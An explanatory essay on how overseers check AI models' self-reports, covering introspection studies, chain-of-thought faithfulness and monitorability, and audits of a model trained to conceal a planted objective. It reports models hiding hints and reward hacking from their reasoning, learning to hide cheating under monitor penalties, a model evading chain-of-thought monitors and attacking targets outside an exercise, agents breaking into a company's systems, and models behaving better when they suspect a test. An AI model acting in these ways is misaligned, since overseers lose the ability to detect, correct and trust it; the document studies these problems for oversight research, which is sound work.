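A model's account of its own processing is hard to check without knowing the right answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic addressed this by adding the activity pattern for a known concept to a model while it was running, then asking whether it detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. This is evidence that the model has some access to its internal states, because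 the concept was nowhere in the text it could read. But the model failed in most trials, and detecting a foreign concept is a much simpler task than describing the steps of a calculation.

Another approach is to train models to describe themselves. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to answer questions such as what a feature represents or which part of the input influenced an output. They used existing interpretability methods to produce the correct answers. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer some new questions of this kind. A model also generally explained itself better than a different model could explain it, even when the other model was more capable.

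That comparison suggests that the models draw on their own internals rather than merely guessing what models tend to do. But the training can be only as good as the methods that supply the answers, and a model would score well for learning to repeat those methods' mistakes.

### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask which internal states a model is able to report at all. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the model's activity at one layer would affect the words it produces now and later. For each layer they calculate

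*J* = average of ∂*h*′ / ∂*h*

where *h* is the activity at that layer for one token, and *h*′ is the activity at the final layer for the same token or a later one. The average covers a thousand prompts. Multiplying any activity at that layer by *J*, and converting the result into words as the model's last step normally does, gives a ranked list of words that the activity tends to make the model say. The averaging separates states that the model could put into words in many contexts from those that happen to affect one particular reply.

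The states that the lens picks out are called the J-space. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache write that these states account for less than 10% of the variance in any layer's activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model than Haiku. The two neuroscientists helped develop the theory of human consciousness that inspired the research.

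When the model worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in its J-space. These are the correct results of each step, so a self-report that listed them could be faithful. But Dehaene and Naccache cite the 36 + 59 case as a sign that the model can't report the steps within a single addition, though they add that the evidence is not yet sufficient. They see a parallel in people, whose introspection is largely limited to slow, step-by-step thinking.

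In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped the J-space state for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When questioned, the model said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the local word for "hello", but it continued the passage in Spanish. The swap had changed its reports without changing the processing that chose the next word. A self-report can therefore match the model's reportable states and still be wrong about what the model is doing.

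Better self-reports could achieve only so much, because much of a model's processing happens outside the J-space. Anthropic says in a summary of the research that most of what a model does, such as using correct grammar or recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space. When the researchers blocked it, the model still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities. However, some information enters the J-space only when it is needed. Models track how many characters a line contains, and this count normally stays outside the J-space but enters it when a task requires the model to use it. Some processing that a model doesn't normally report might become reportable in the same way.

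Gurnee and colleagues also tried to change a model's reasoning by training its reports. They trained the model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behavior then improved in similar situations where nobody interrupted. Removing the corresponding states from the J-space largely reversed the improvement. This suggests that training a model's reports can change the computation they describe, and so might bring the two closer together. But the study measured behavior, so it doesn't establish that the model's explanations became more accurate.

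### Doubts about the workspace

Anthropic invited the outside commentaries on this research, and they are mostly favorable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an openly available model. In their commentary, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, most of them at the nonprofit Eleos AI Research, accept that the model can both report some of its states and use them in reasoning. They are less sure that these states form a single workspace. Some might be useful for arithmetic and others for creative writing, with separate mechanisms that have little influence on each other. If so, an accurate report about one task would be weak evidence that the model reports accurately on another.

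They also point out that the lens selects states for their influence on future words, so the finding that these states have unusually wide effects inside the model is less surprising than it sounds. They don't regard the result as trivial, though. An account of how information enters the supposed workspace could provide more evidence, but the researchers do not yet have one.

In its basic form, the lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token in the model's vocabulary. Many concepts need several tokens, and "sheepdog" may be one of them even though "dog" has its own token. So if an overseer looks for a concept with the lens and doesn't find it, the model may still be using it.

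## Written reasoning: what users are shown and what monitors read

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read it without special tools, and a developer can have a second model read far more of it than people could. A model can use its chain of thought to work out the answer, so this text is more likely to be faithful than an explanation written afterward, such as Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59.

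In September 2024 OpenAI released o1. It had used reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, to train the model to reason at length. Users saw a model-written summary of o1's chain of thought but could not see the chain of thought itself.

### A summary for users, the raw text for OpenAI

OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), explains why users and monitors see different text. OpenAI hoped to monitor the model's raw reasoning, for instance for signs that the model was manipulating a user. If the reasoning was faithful and legible, it would let OpenAI "read the mind" of the model. To keep it that way, OpenAI could not train the model to make its reasoning follow content rules or suit users' preferences. The reasoning might therefore contain things OpenAI did not want users to see, so OpenAI hid it from them.

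OpenAI also mentioned user experience and competitive advantage. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took the second to mean keeping rivals from training their own models on the reasoning. As a software developer who builds on language models, he was unhappy to lose the raw text. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding it had disadvantages and tried to partly make up for them by teaching o1 to repeat any useful ideas in its answer.

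In 2025, Anthropic and Google moved from showing users raw reasoning to showing summaries. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed the reasoning of its R1 model in full. It also released R1's weights, so anyone who runs the model on their own computers can read everything it writes.

At OpenAI, even outside testers have only limited access to the raw text in late 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra, the company's new flagship model, and could read its chain of thought on two of them. Apollo never had this access to the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI's own monitors read Astra's reasoning whenever the model uses tools, inside the company and in customers' work. The difference in access is therefore mostly between the developer and everyone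 else, including some overseers. The EU's AI Office could probably demand the raw text under its evaluation powers.

A summary can misdescribe the model because it omits part of the chain of thought, or because the chain of thought itself omits something that influenced the model. Suppose the bank had used a reasoning model to read its loan files, and Marsh had influenced the model's decision. An auditor with both texts would notice if the chain of thought mentioned Marsh and the summary did not. If neither text mentioned Marsh, comparing them would not reveal the omission.

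### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Turpin and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration of the second problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They asked GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, using prompts designed to push the models toward a particular answer. Some prompts included an answer suggested by the user, and others included worked examples whose correct answer was always (A). Accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' reasoning argued for the wrong answers, and only one of the 426 such explanations the researchers read mentioned what had biased the model.

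Neither model had received the kind of training that produced o1. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two that had, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question with and without a hint. The six kinds of hint included a remark by the user, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a message offering an answer obtained through unauthorized access. When the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether it acknowledged using the hint in its chain of thought. A switch is good evidence that the hint affected the answer, and they adjusted the scores for answers that would have changed by chance.

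Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%. The figures were 20% and 29% for hints that involved something improper, which are the cases an overseer would most want to know about. Both models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

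Chen and colleagues also studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. They built six training environments where the hint pointed to a wrong answer and the scoring rewarded that answer. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of the questions. In five of the six environments, they mentioned using the hint less than 2% of the time, so a developer who relied on the chain of thought would have missed nearly all of the reward hacking.

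### Explaining or detecting

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) draws on results like these to argue that a chain of thought should be accepted as an explanation only after researchers have tested whether its steps caused the answer, for example by changing a step and checking whether the answer changes too. About a quarter of the 1,000 recent papers it surveyed treated the chain of thought as a way to interpret a model. The paper objects that a model processes many things in parallel, while its written reasoning presents a single line of steps. It adds that a model may make a mistake in a written step, correct it without writing down the correction, and still reach the right answer.

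*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should monitor the text anyway, partly because models need it for long calculations. A language model has a fixed number of layers, and the result of a late layer can reach an early one only through a token that the model writes and then reads. A calculation with more steps in a row than the layers can perform must therefore go through the text, which serves as working memory. A model that needs many steps to plan something harmful would have to write at least some of them down. For easier tasks, a model doesn't need to write its steps but may still tend to, and this tendency could disappear.

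The hint experiments hardly test the first part of this argument. Copying an answer from the metadata doesn't require a long calculation, so the model can do it without writing anything. The experiments do show that models don't reliably write down their reasoning.

The two papers judge written reasoning by different standards, so they conflict less than their titles suggest, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed both. Barez and colleagues ask whether the reasoning explains an answer, which requires it to include whatever decided the answer. Korbak and colleagues ask whether it helps detect misbehavior, and one revealing sentence may be enough for that, even if the rest is inaccurate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the second standard when it defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions.

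A rough calculation shows how much the choice of standard matters. Suppose a model misbehaves *n* times, mentions it each time with probability *p*, and a monitor catches every mention. If the occasions are independent, the chance of at least one catch is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model discloses what influenced its answer 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, the chance that it does so at least once in ten occasions is 94%, although three in four of its explanations would be unfaithful. At the 2% rate from the reward-hacking test, the chance is only 18%. Repetition also doesn't help when the first occasion does the damage. Chen and colleagues therefore regard monitoring as a promising way to notice misbehavior during training and testing, but not as a way to rule it out.

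In a test reported in the system card, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to be on by accident. In some runs, Astra attacked simulated targets that were not part of the exercise. AISI examined a selection of runs where this was more likely, and in all of them Astra considered in its reasoning what the exercise allowed. It often asked for permission, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only messages that it had identified in its reasoning as automated. The reasoning was good evidence of misconduct, because a monitor could learn from it that Astra had not simply overlooked the limits. The cause remained unclear, because Astra also often raised the possibility that the whole setup was simulated, and AISI could not tell how far this had influenced what it did.

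Investigators have relied on chains of thought after a real incident too. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents (models that act on their own using software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research, who led one of the investigations, wrote that it would have been greatly hindered without chain-of-thought transcripts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

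### Why training the text can spoil it

An OpenAI study of reasoning models found that penalizing a model in training for plans to cheat that a monitor finds in its reasoning can backfire. The models often stated their intentions openly, sometimes as plainly as "Let's hack". When their chain of thought was strongly supervised, they could learn to hide these intentions and keep misbehaving.

For example, a model might have to repair a program, with a reward equal to the share of tests the program passes. An honest repair would pass 60% of the tests, while cheating would pass all of them. The developer would then deduct 0.5 from the reward whenever a grader, a second model that scores the output, finds a plan to cheat in the chain of thought.

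| What the model does | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the program honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cheats and writes that it is cheating | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Cheats and writes nothing about it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Only the penalty makes the reward favor silence about cheating. Silent cheating then earns the most, so training pushes the model toward it. The penalty would work as intended only if the model could not cheat without writing the plan down, because honest work would then earn more than cheating. Developers usually don't know whether this is the case, so after such training, an innocent-looking chain of thought could mean either that the model has stopped cheating or that it has stopped mentioning it.

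Training the reasoning text to please users has a similar effect. If people gave lower ratings to reasoning that sounded unsure or unkind, the model would learn to leave such passages out, whether or not the doubts still affected its answers. Showing users a summary avoids this problem, because the developer can make the summary pleasant without training the raw text to be. However, the summary that users read is then under pressure to sound plausible.

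OpenAI's policy is to avoid grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but it discovered that it had accidentally done so in some of the training for recent models. After investigating, it was less concerned about these incidents, though it still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make chains of thought less informative. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. For Astra, OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it was "fairly confident" there had been no significant direct grading of the chain of thought. Indirect pressure is harder to rule out because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding a certain style of answer might also change the reasoning.

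### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and that its chain of thought is less likely to include incriminating information. Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI calls preserving monitorability "a core goal" of its research, and concludes that it also needs auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

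The test suite comes from Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring monitorability*. A model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. Some tests repeat the hint design and ask the monitor whether a change to the prompt influenced the answer. Others ask which steps the model took on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether it exploited the scoring of a coding task. The score combines two rates:

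g-mean² = share of true cases detected × share of false cases cleared

A monitor that detects 80% of the misbehavior and clears 90% of the innocent runs scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nobody. OpenAI gave the monitor three different views of the same runs:

| What the monitor sees besides the prompt | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
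| Actions and final answers | Higher |
| All of these | Lower at most lengths |

Monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than those that saw only actions. Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more of them were empty or nearly empty, and they often left out information the monitor needed. When the two models wrote about the same amount, much of the difference disappeared. But in Chen and colleagues' study, the longer chains were less faithful, so length alone is a poor guide to how useful a chain is to a monitor.

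In a few tests, the difference remained even at equal length. In the "Patient Opinion" set of health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers. Astra's chain of thought, which a monitor reads, was less candid about this than GPT-5.6 Sol's and gave a rationale that looked independent of the change, much as GPT-3.5's had in 2023. But Astra's final answers, which users read, mentioned the influence more often than Sol's did, and OpenAI counts this as a clear improvement in faithfulness.

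The system card also reports that Astra could do far more with reasoning switched off than earlier models could. AISI's tests suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. (OpenAI has no current plans to offer this setting to customers.) Korbak and colleagues' argument that a model must write down its steps still holds for tasks beyond that length, and OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could disguise reasoning it needed as unrelated text. But a monitor has little more than actions to go on for the growing range of tasks below that length.

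OpenAI does not yet know why Astra has more control over its written reasoning. In March 2026 the company had found such control to be rare, and The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions about how to write its reasoning only 0.3% of the time when the text was 10,000 characters long. Reinforcement learning reduced control in that study, whereas Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning.

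One suspected cause of the increase in control is Astra's architecture. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety researchers' alarm over Astra's use of looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing a token. OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause the increase. The researchers worried less about Astra than about other companies following its precedent and taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

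OpenAI released Astra despite these results because other tests indicated that it was better behaved. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI repeated the comparison without those tasks and still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra. That check depends on a model writing down its suspicion of a test, and Astra writes less than GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) describes it as very likely that within a year the chain of thought will no longer be adequate for what OpenAI now uses it for.

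### Since September

The trend continued with the next release. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a commentary on the system card from November, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The commentary adds that monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage, "for now".

Inc. Russia reports that an OpenAI study of the company's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra links the loss of transparency to greater capability, choices of architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing power. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, so a company that answers millions of requests has a reason to prefer the larger one. In some tests, models with more control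 over their reasoning were no better at avoiding monitors, so the researchers treat control only as an indirect sign of risk.

OpenAI has published much of its test suite so that other developers can report their own results. It says in the system card that it will not accept further losses beyond a limit, which it does not state, without new ways to show that a model's good behavior extends to new situations. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, suggested that developers across the industry stop at an agreed level of capability until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. OpenAI is investigating candidates, including monitors that read a model's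 internal activations instead of its text.

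## Auditing a model trained to hide an objective

An overseer who examines a model and finds nothing wrong usually can't tell whether the model is sound or the examination missed something. One way to measure how much an examination misses is to plant a fault first. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, working at Anthropic, trained a version of Claude to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams of researchers who didn't know the objective to find it.

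### Planting the objective

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores answers roughly as human raters would. If the reward model has a bias, the chatbot can learn to exploit it. Marks and colleagues invented 52 such biases, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. In one, reward models give recipes higher scores for including chocolate, whatever the dish. In another, they give Python code higher scores for naming variables in a style unusual for Python. The hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, even when users would have preferred a different answer.

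Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, using the same three stages of training. The model first learned from invented documents that described the biases. The researchers then trained it to exploit most of these biases, and finally trained it not to reveal the objective when questioned. Secrecy was also part of the objective itself, because one invented bias was that reward models give extremely low scores to any answer admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behavior.

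Sheshadri and colleagues left five biases out of the second stage, as Marks and colleagues had done, so the rebuilt model had encountered these only in the documents. It still learned to exploit them, which suggests that it had learned the general objective and not just a list of habits. After the third stage, it almost never mentioned the biases, even when the model interrogating it had already been given the secret.

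*Split Personality Training* (2026), which tests another auditing method on the rebuilt model, notes that outside reviewers can't detect the model's biases from outputs alone, because the biases are artificial. A reviewer might find chocolate in a stew recipe odd, but probably wouldn't connect it with an answer about photosynthesis that ends by recommending documentaries.

### What the four teams found

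Three teams could inspect the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it failed despite extensive efforts. Marks told VentureBeat that such audits take a few days of work.

The training data was one source of evidence, because it included documents that described the biases outright. Another was the model's internal features, which the researchers extracted with a sparse autoencoder. This is a close relative of the network that Lindsey and colleagues used to trace Haiku's addition, but it reconstructs the model's activations at one point instead of imitating an MLP. From an activation *h* it calculates a list of features *f*, and from those an approximation *h*′ of the original:

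*f* = max(0, *W* · *h* + *b*)

*h*′ = *D* · *f* + *c*

Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *D* and *c* so that *h*′ stays close to *h* while few features are active at a time. Some features were active when the model's computation involved its hidden objective, even if the prompt was harmless.

The third source was the model's behavior in formats that its secrecy training had not covered. That training applied to the assistant's side of a conversation. Marks and colleagues reported that the model disclosed the biases in 1.2% of samples when it was made to write the user's next message, and in 11.4% when it was asked to continue a third-person text about the assistant.

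Even the lower rate could be enough for an auditor who samples many times, since the chance of at least one disclosure in 100 samples is about 70%. However, Sheshadri and colleagues' example of a third-person prompt already mentions chocolate in recipes, so whoever wrote it must have noticed something odd about the recipes. Both techniques also failed on the rebuilt model after secrecy training.

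The experiment can't show which kind of access mattered most, because the fourth team had neither the weights nor the data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, concludes that success relied heavily on the training data. If so, the result may be too encouraging, because the training data for a real model is unlikely to contain documents that describe its faults. The bank's old loan files, for example, contained the pattern that linked Marsh to default, but no document that described it.

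The internal evidence had a similar advantage, because the autoencoder in the original audit was also trained on the invented documents. Sheshadri and colleagues used an ordinary autoencoder and still found a feature that was active wherever the rebuilt model exploited a bias. Examples include urging users to vote and quoting a country's population in parentheses. But the same feature is also active on chemistry terms, and the researchers don't know whether it would have led an audit team to the objective.

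### A test with a known answer

Jacovi and Goldberg objected that people asked whether an explanation is faithful don't know the right answer. In an auditing game, the people who planted the objective know the answer, so they can mark the auditors' answer right or wrong. A satisfaction survey doesn't include this check. A team could write a clear, confident report that the model is too eager to please its users, and readers might rate it highly even though it would be wrong.

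To win the game, teams had to name the model's objective. A team could do this by finding the invented documents and confirming the biases with a few prompts, without knowing what any layer of the model does. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the game as "fundamentally about whether we can understand what's going on inside a model", which is only partly right. Winning requires a true account of what the model pursues, but not a faithful account of how it produces each answer. For that, researchers need tests like the ones in which Ameisen and colleagues altered features and checked the effects.

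The game also doesn't measure false alarms, because there was always something to find. To measure them, it would have to include models without a planted flaw, as Adebayo and colleagues' study of spurious cues did.

### Auditors that can repeat the test

Human teams can play each game only once, since afterward they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* therefore replaced them with AI agents. An agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools solved the Marks game in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to solving the game. However, Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

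*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. The researchers planted each behavior in some models through example conversations and in others through documents describing it, then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

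| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answers for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model toward honesty from inside | 22.3% |

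The best tools don't need access to the model's internals. Text completion, which gives the model raw text to continue outside the chat format, worked best on models that had learned their behavior from documents. The five white-box tools, which do use the internals, raised the average success rate on document-trained models from 40.2% to 46.9% when the secrecy training was mild, but lowered it by three to four percentage points when the training was strict. On models that had learned from conversations and had strict secrecy training, nine of the twelve added tools, white-box or not, did worse than plain chat. Nobody knows which of these training methods produces models most like a future model that develops a fault on its own.

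Using plain chat on a document-trained model, the agent identified one behavior, skepticism toward AI regulation, in only 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it noticed features related to AI governance, asked about specific policies and succeeded in 8 runs. But with each of two black-box tools that had a helper, it succeeded in 15. For another behavior, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's own researchers, none of the white-box tools helped. When the model was made to write user messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and this clue led the agent to the answer in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

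A tool can also find the right evidence without helping the auditor. One planted behavior was to write code that just returns the expected test results. The autoencoder identified features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. In another case, summaries of test conversations directly described a model's growing enthusiasm, but the agent misread it as sycophancy, and an overseer could easily have believed its report.

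Sheshadri and colleagues count a run as successful if any of the agent's ten final guesses is right, but in a real audit nobody would know which of the ten to believe. They also planted each fault with a short round of extra training, which tends to leave visible traces, so faults that develop gradually may be harder to find. Their results don't show that white-box tools are useless in general. They mention an earlier game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

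### Audits before release

Anthropic used these methods on Claude Opus 4 before releasing it in 2025. Anthropic reports that its agents helped with the audit and that one of them, by holding hundreds of conversations with the model, found behaviors described in the system card, including a "spiritual bliss" state that conversations could drift into. These findings are about a real model, but they came from its outputs, not its internals.

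The pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a clearer case where examining a model's internals added information. According to Google DeepMind, the model misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, an unexpected drop from earlier results. It had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognized one, so its outputs alone could not show how it would act when it did not suspect a test.

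Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a steering vector to find out. Researchers can make one by recording the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, here one that suggests a test and one that doesn't, and subtracting:

*v* = *h*(test) − *h*(no test)

Researchers replace the model's activation *h* with *h* − α*v* while it runs, where α sets the strength of the change. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases when its representation of being tested was partly suppressed. A vector from a single pair of prompts worked best. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) likewise emphasizes that simple steering beat more complex methods.

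The true rate could be higher than 8%, because the steering only partly removed the model's awareness of tests. It could also be lower, because changing activations can itself cause odd behavior. In AuditBench, for example, models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they did not have. Google DeepMind calls it a core difficulty to tell whether steering changed a model's behavior by removing test awareness or through such side effects.

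The researchers also had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside Sonnet 4.5. They used its internals to run a better test, not to explain its decisions.

In both audits, Anthropic built the models, chose the tests and decided what to publish. Google DeepMind, a rival, has described the work favorably, but its account is not an independent replication, which would require white-box access to Claude. The EU's AI Office could demand such access, but most outside researchers cannot. In 2025 Marks told VentureBeat that it was still a little too early to require audits for hidden objectives, but that they should perhaps become standard industry practice that year.

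### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Researchers at Google DeepMind have been among the main critics of sparse autoencoders, after working on them for much of 2024. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an autoencoder against, so in 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether autoencoders were useful for a practical task, detecting prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful.

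They compared them with a linear probe, one of the simplest ways to read a model's activations. It calculates

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

and flags the prompt if the score is high enough. Researchers set the weights *w* using prompts that people have already labeled harmful or harmless. Smith and colleagues trained on about 4,000 prompts. They then tested on about 3,900 from other sources, including new jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards) and harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

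The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. A detector using only one autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One using about 20 features fitted them, but did clearly worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe that read the autoencoder's reconstruction *h*′ instead of the original *h* also did worse on the new prompts, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information about harmful intent.

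Smith and colleagues decided to give autoencoder research lower priority. This experiment alone would not have persuaded them, but other groups were similarly disappointed when they tried to remove knowledge from models or steer them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) later tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

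The comparison with probes counts against autoencoders less in auditing than in monitoring. A probe needs labeled examples, so someone must already know what to look for. An autoencoder can suggest a feature that nobody had thought of, which an auditor needs when the fault is unknown. Smith and colleagues still expected autoencoders to be useful for this and cited the Marks game as an example. Their own autoencoder had revealed that harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in irrelevant formatting, such as ending in brackets. But this advantage may also be small, since *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods were similarly good at spotting misleading patterns in data.

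A probe can also detect harmful intent very well without explaining the model's behavior. It shows that the activations contain information about harmful intent, but not whether that information affects what the model writes.

### The turn to practical goals

By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal, which still seems far out of reach to Google DeepMind. Autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing, and when researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts can compensate and make the result misleading. The team now chooses a practical problem, starts with the simplest method and adds complexity only if that fails. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the work, describes him as even more pessimistic and says he sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI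 systems are thinking.

Critics of this turn think it could prevent unplanned discoveries. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* replied that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone restricted themselves to plans likely to produce results within ten years. An objection in the discussion of *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is that interpretability research must now compete with black-box methods on performance, so work may survive because it scores well rather than because it improves understanding.

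Google DeepMind answers that a practical task can itself test understanding, as the Marks game does, and that ambitious research should continue as one approach among several. This is reasonable if the tasks are well chosen. If auditors can win by searching documents, for example, the game tests skill at searching, so researchers who want to measure knowledge of the model's internals need to withhold the documents.

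### What a clean audit is worth

Marks hopes that a developer will one day give a model to the best auditors available and gain some assurance if they find no hidden goal. How much assurance depends on how often such auditors find a goal that is there. If a share *p* of models have a hidden fault, and an audit detects a fault with probability *d* and never accuses a sound model, then

share of faulty models among those that pass = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *p* · *d*)

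Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of models have a hidden fault:

| Detection rate | Where the rate comes from | Faulty models among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 22.2% | Average over tools on the hardest AuditBench models | 8.0% |
| 42% | Pooled agents on the Marks game | 6.1% |
| 86.6% | Best tool on the easiest AuditBench models | 1.5% |
| 99% | Invented | 0.1% |

At the lower detection rates, passing the audit hardly changes the odds that a model has a fault. These rates also come from tests on planted faults, and the rate for real ones is unknown.

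In their survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez and colleagues explain why a search of a model's internals is particularly likely to miss something. If researchers could examine only 30% of a model's computations, a mechanism for deception might be in the other 70%. They might also study the 1,000 features with the most dangerous-sounding labels and miss a harmful one with an innocent label. A clear, plausible label can misdescribe a feature's role in the model's computation. If the search uses a simplified copy of the model, the mechanism may exist only in the original. And if developers train against what their internal monitors detect, or models learn how the monitors work, the models may learn to hide the relevant activity.

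Even a careful explanation of a mechanism may need revision. Barez and colleagues describe networks trained on group operations, a type of algebra problem. One team explained the algorithm these networks had learned, a second argued that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third showed that both were incomplete. Language models are far harder to explain than these networks.

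Internal methods are still useful. In their survey, Barez and colleagues cite "sleeper agents", models with a planted harmful behavior that appears only after a trigger. Standard behavioral tests missed this behavior, but researchers could detect it from the models' activations. Barez and colleagues consider such analysis indispensable in the near future for diagnosing failures that behavioral tests miss, provided that developers combine it with those tests. They also recommend that reports state how much of a model the researchers examined. For example, others can check the claim that there is "no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores", but the evidence does not support the broader claim that no deception circuit exists.

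### Planted faults and confirmed faults

The Marks game suggests that an overseer's account of a model doesn't have to be complete if its findings can be confirmed. The winning teams left most of the model unexplained, but they named an objective that the people who planted it could confirm. In a real audit, nobody knows the answer beforehand, so auditors have to confirm their finding later, with a different test or by observing the model in use. The 8% figure for Sonnet 4.5 would be more convincing if tests that the model couldn't recognize as tests gave a similar rate without steering.

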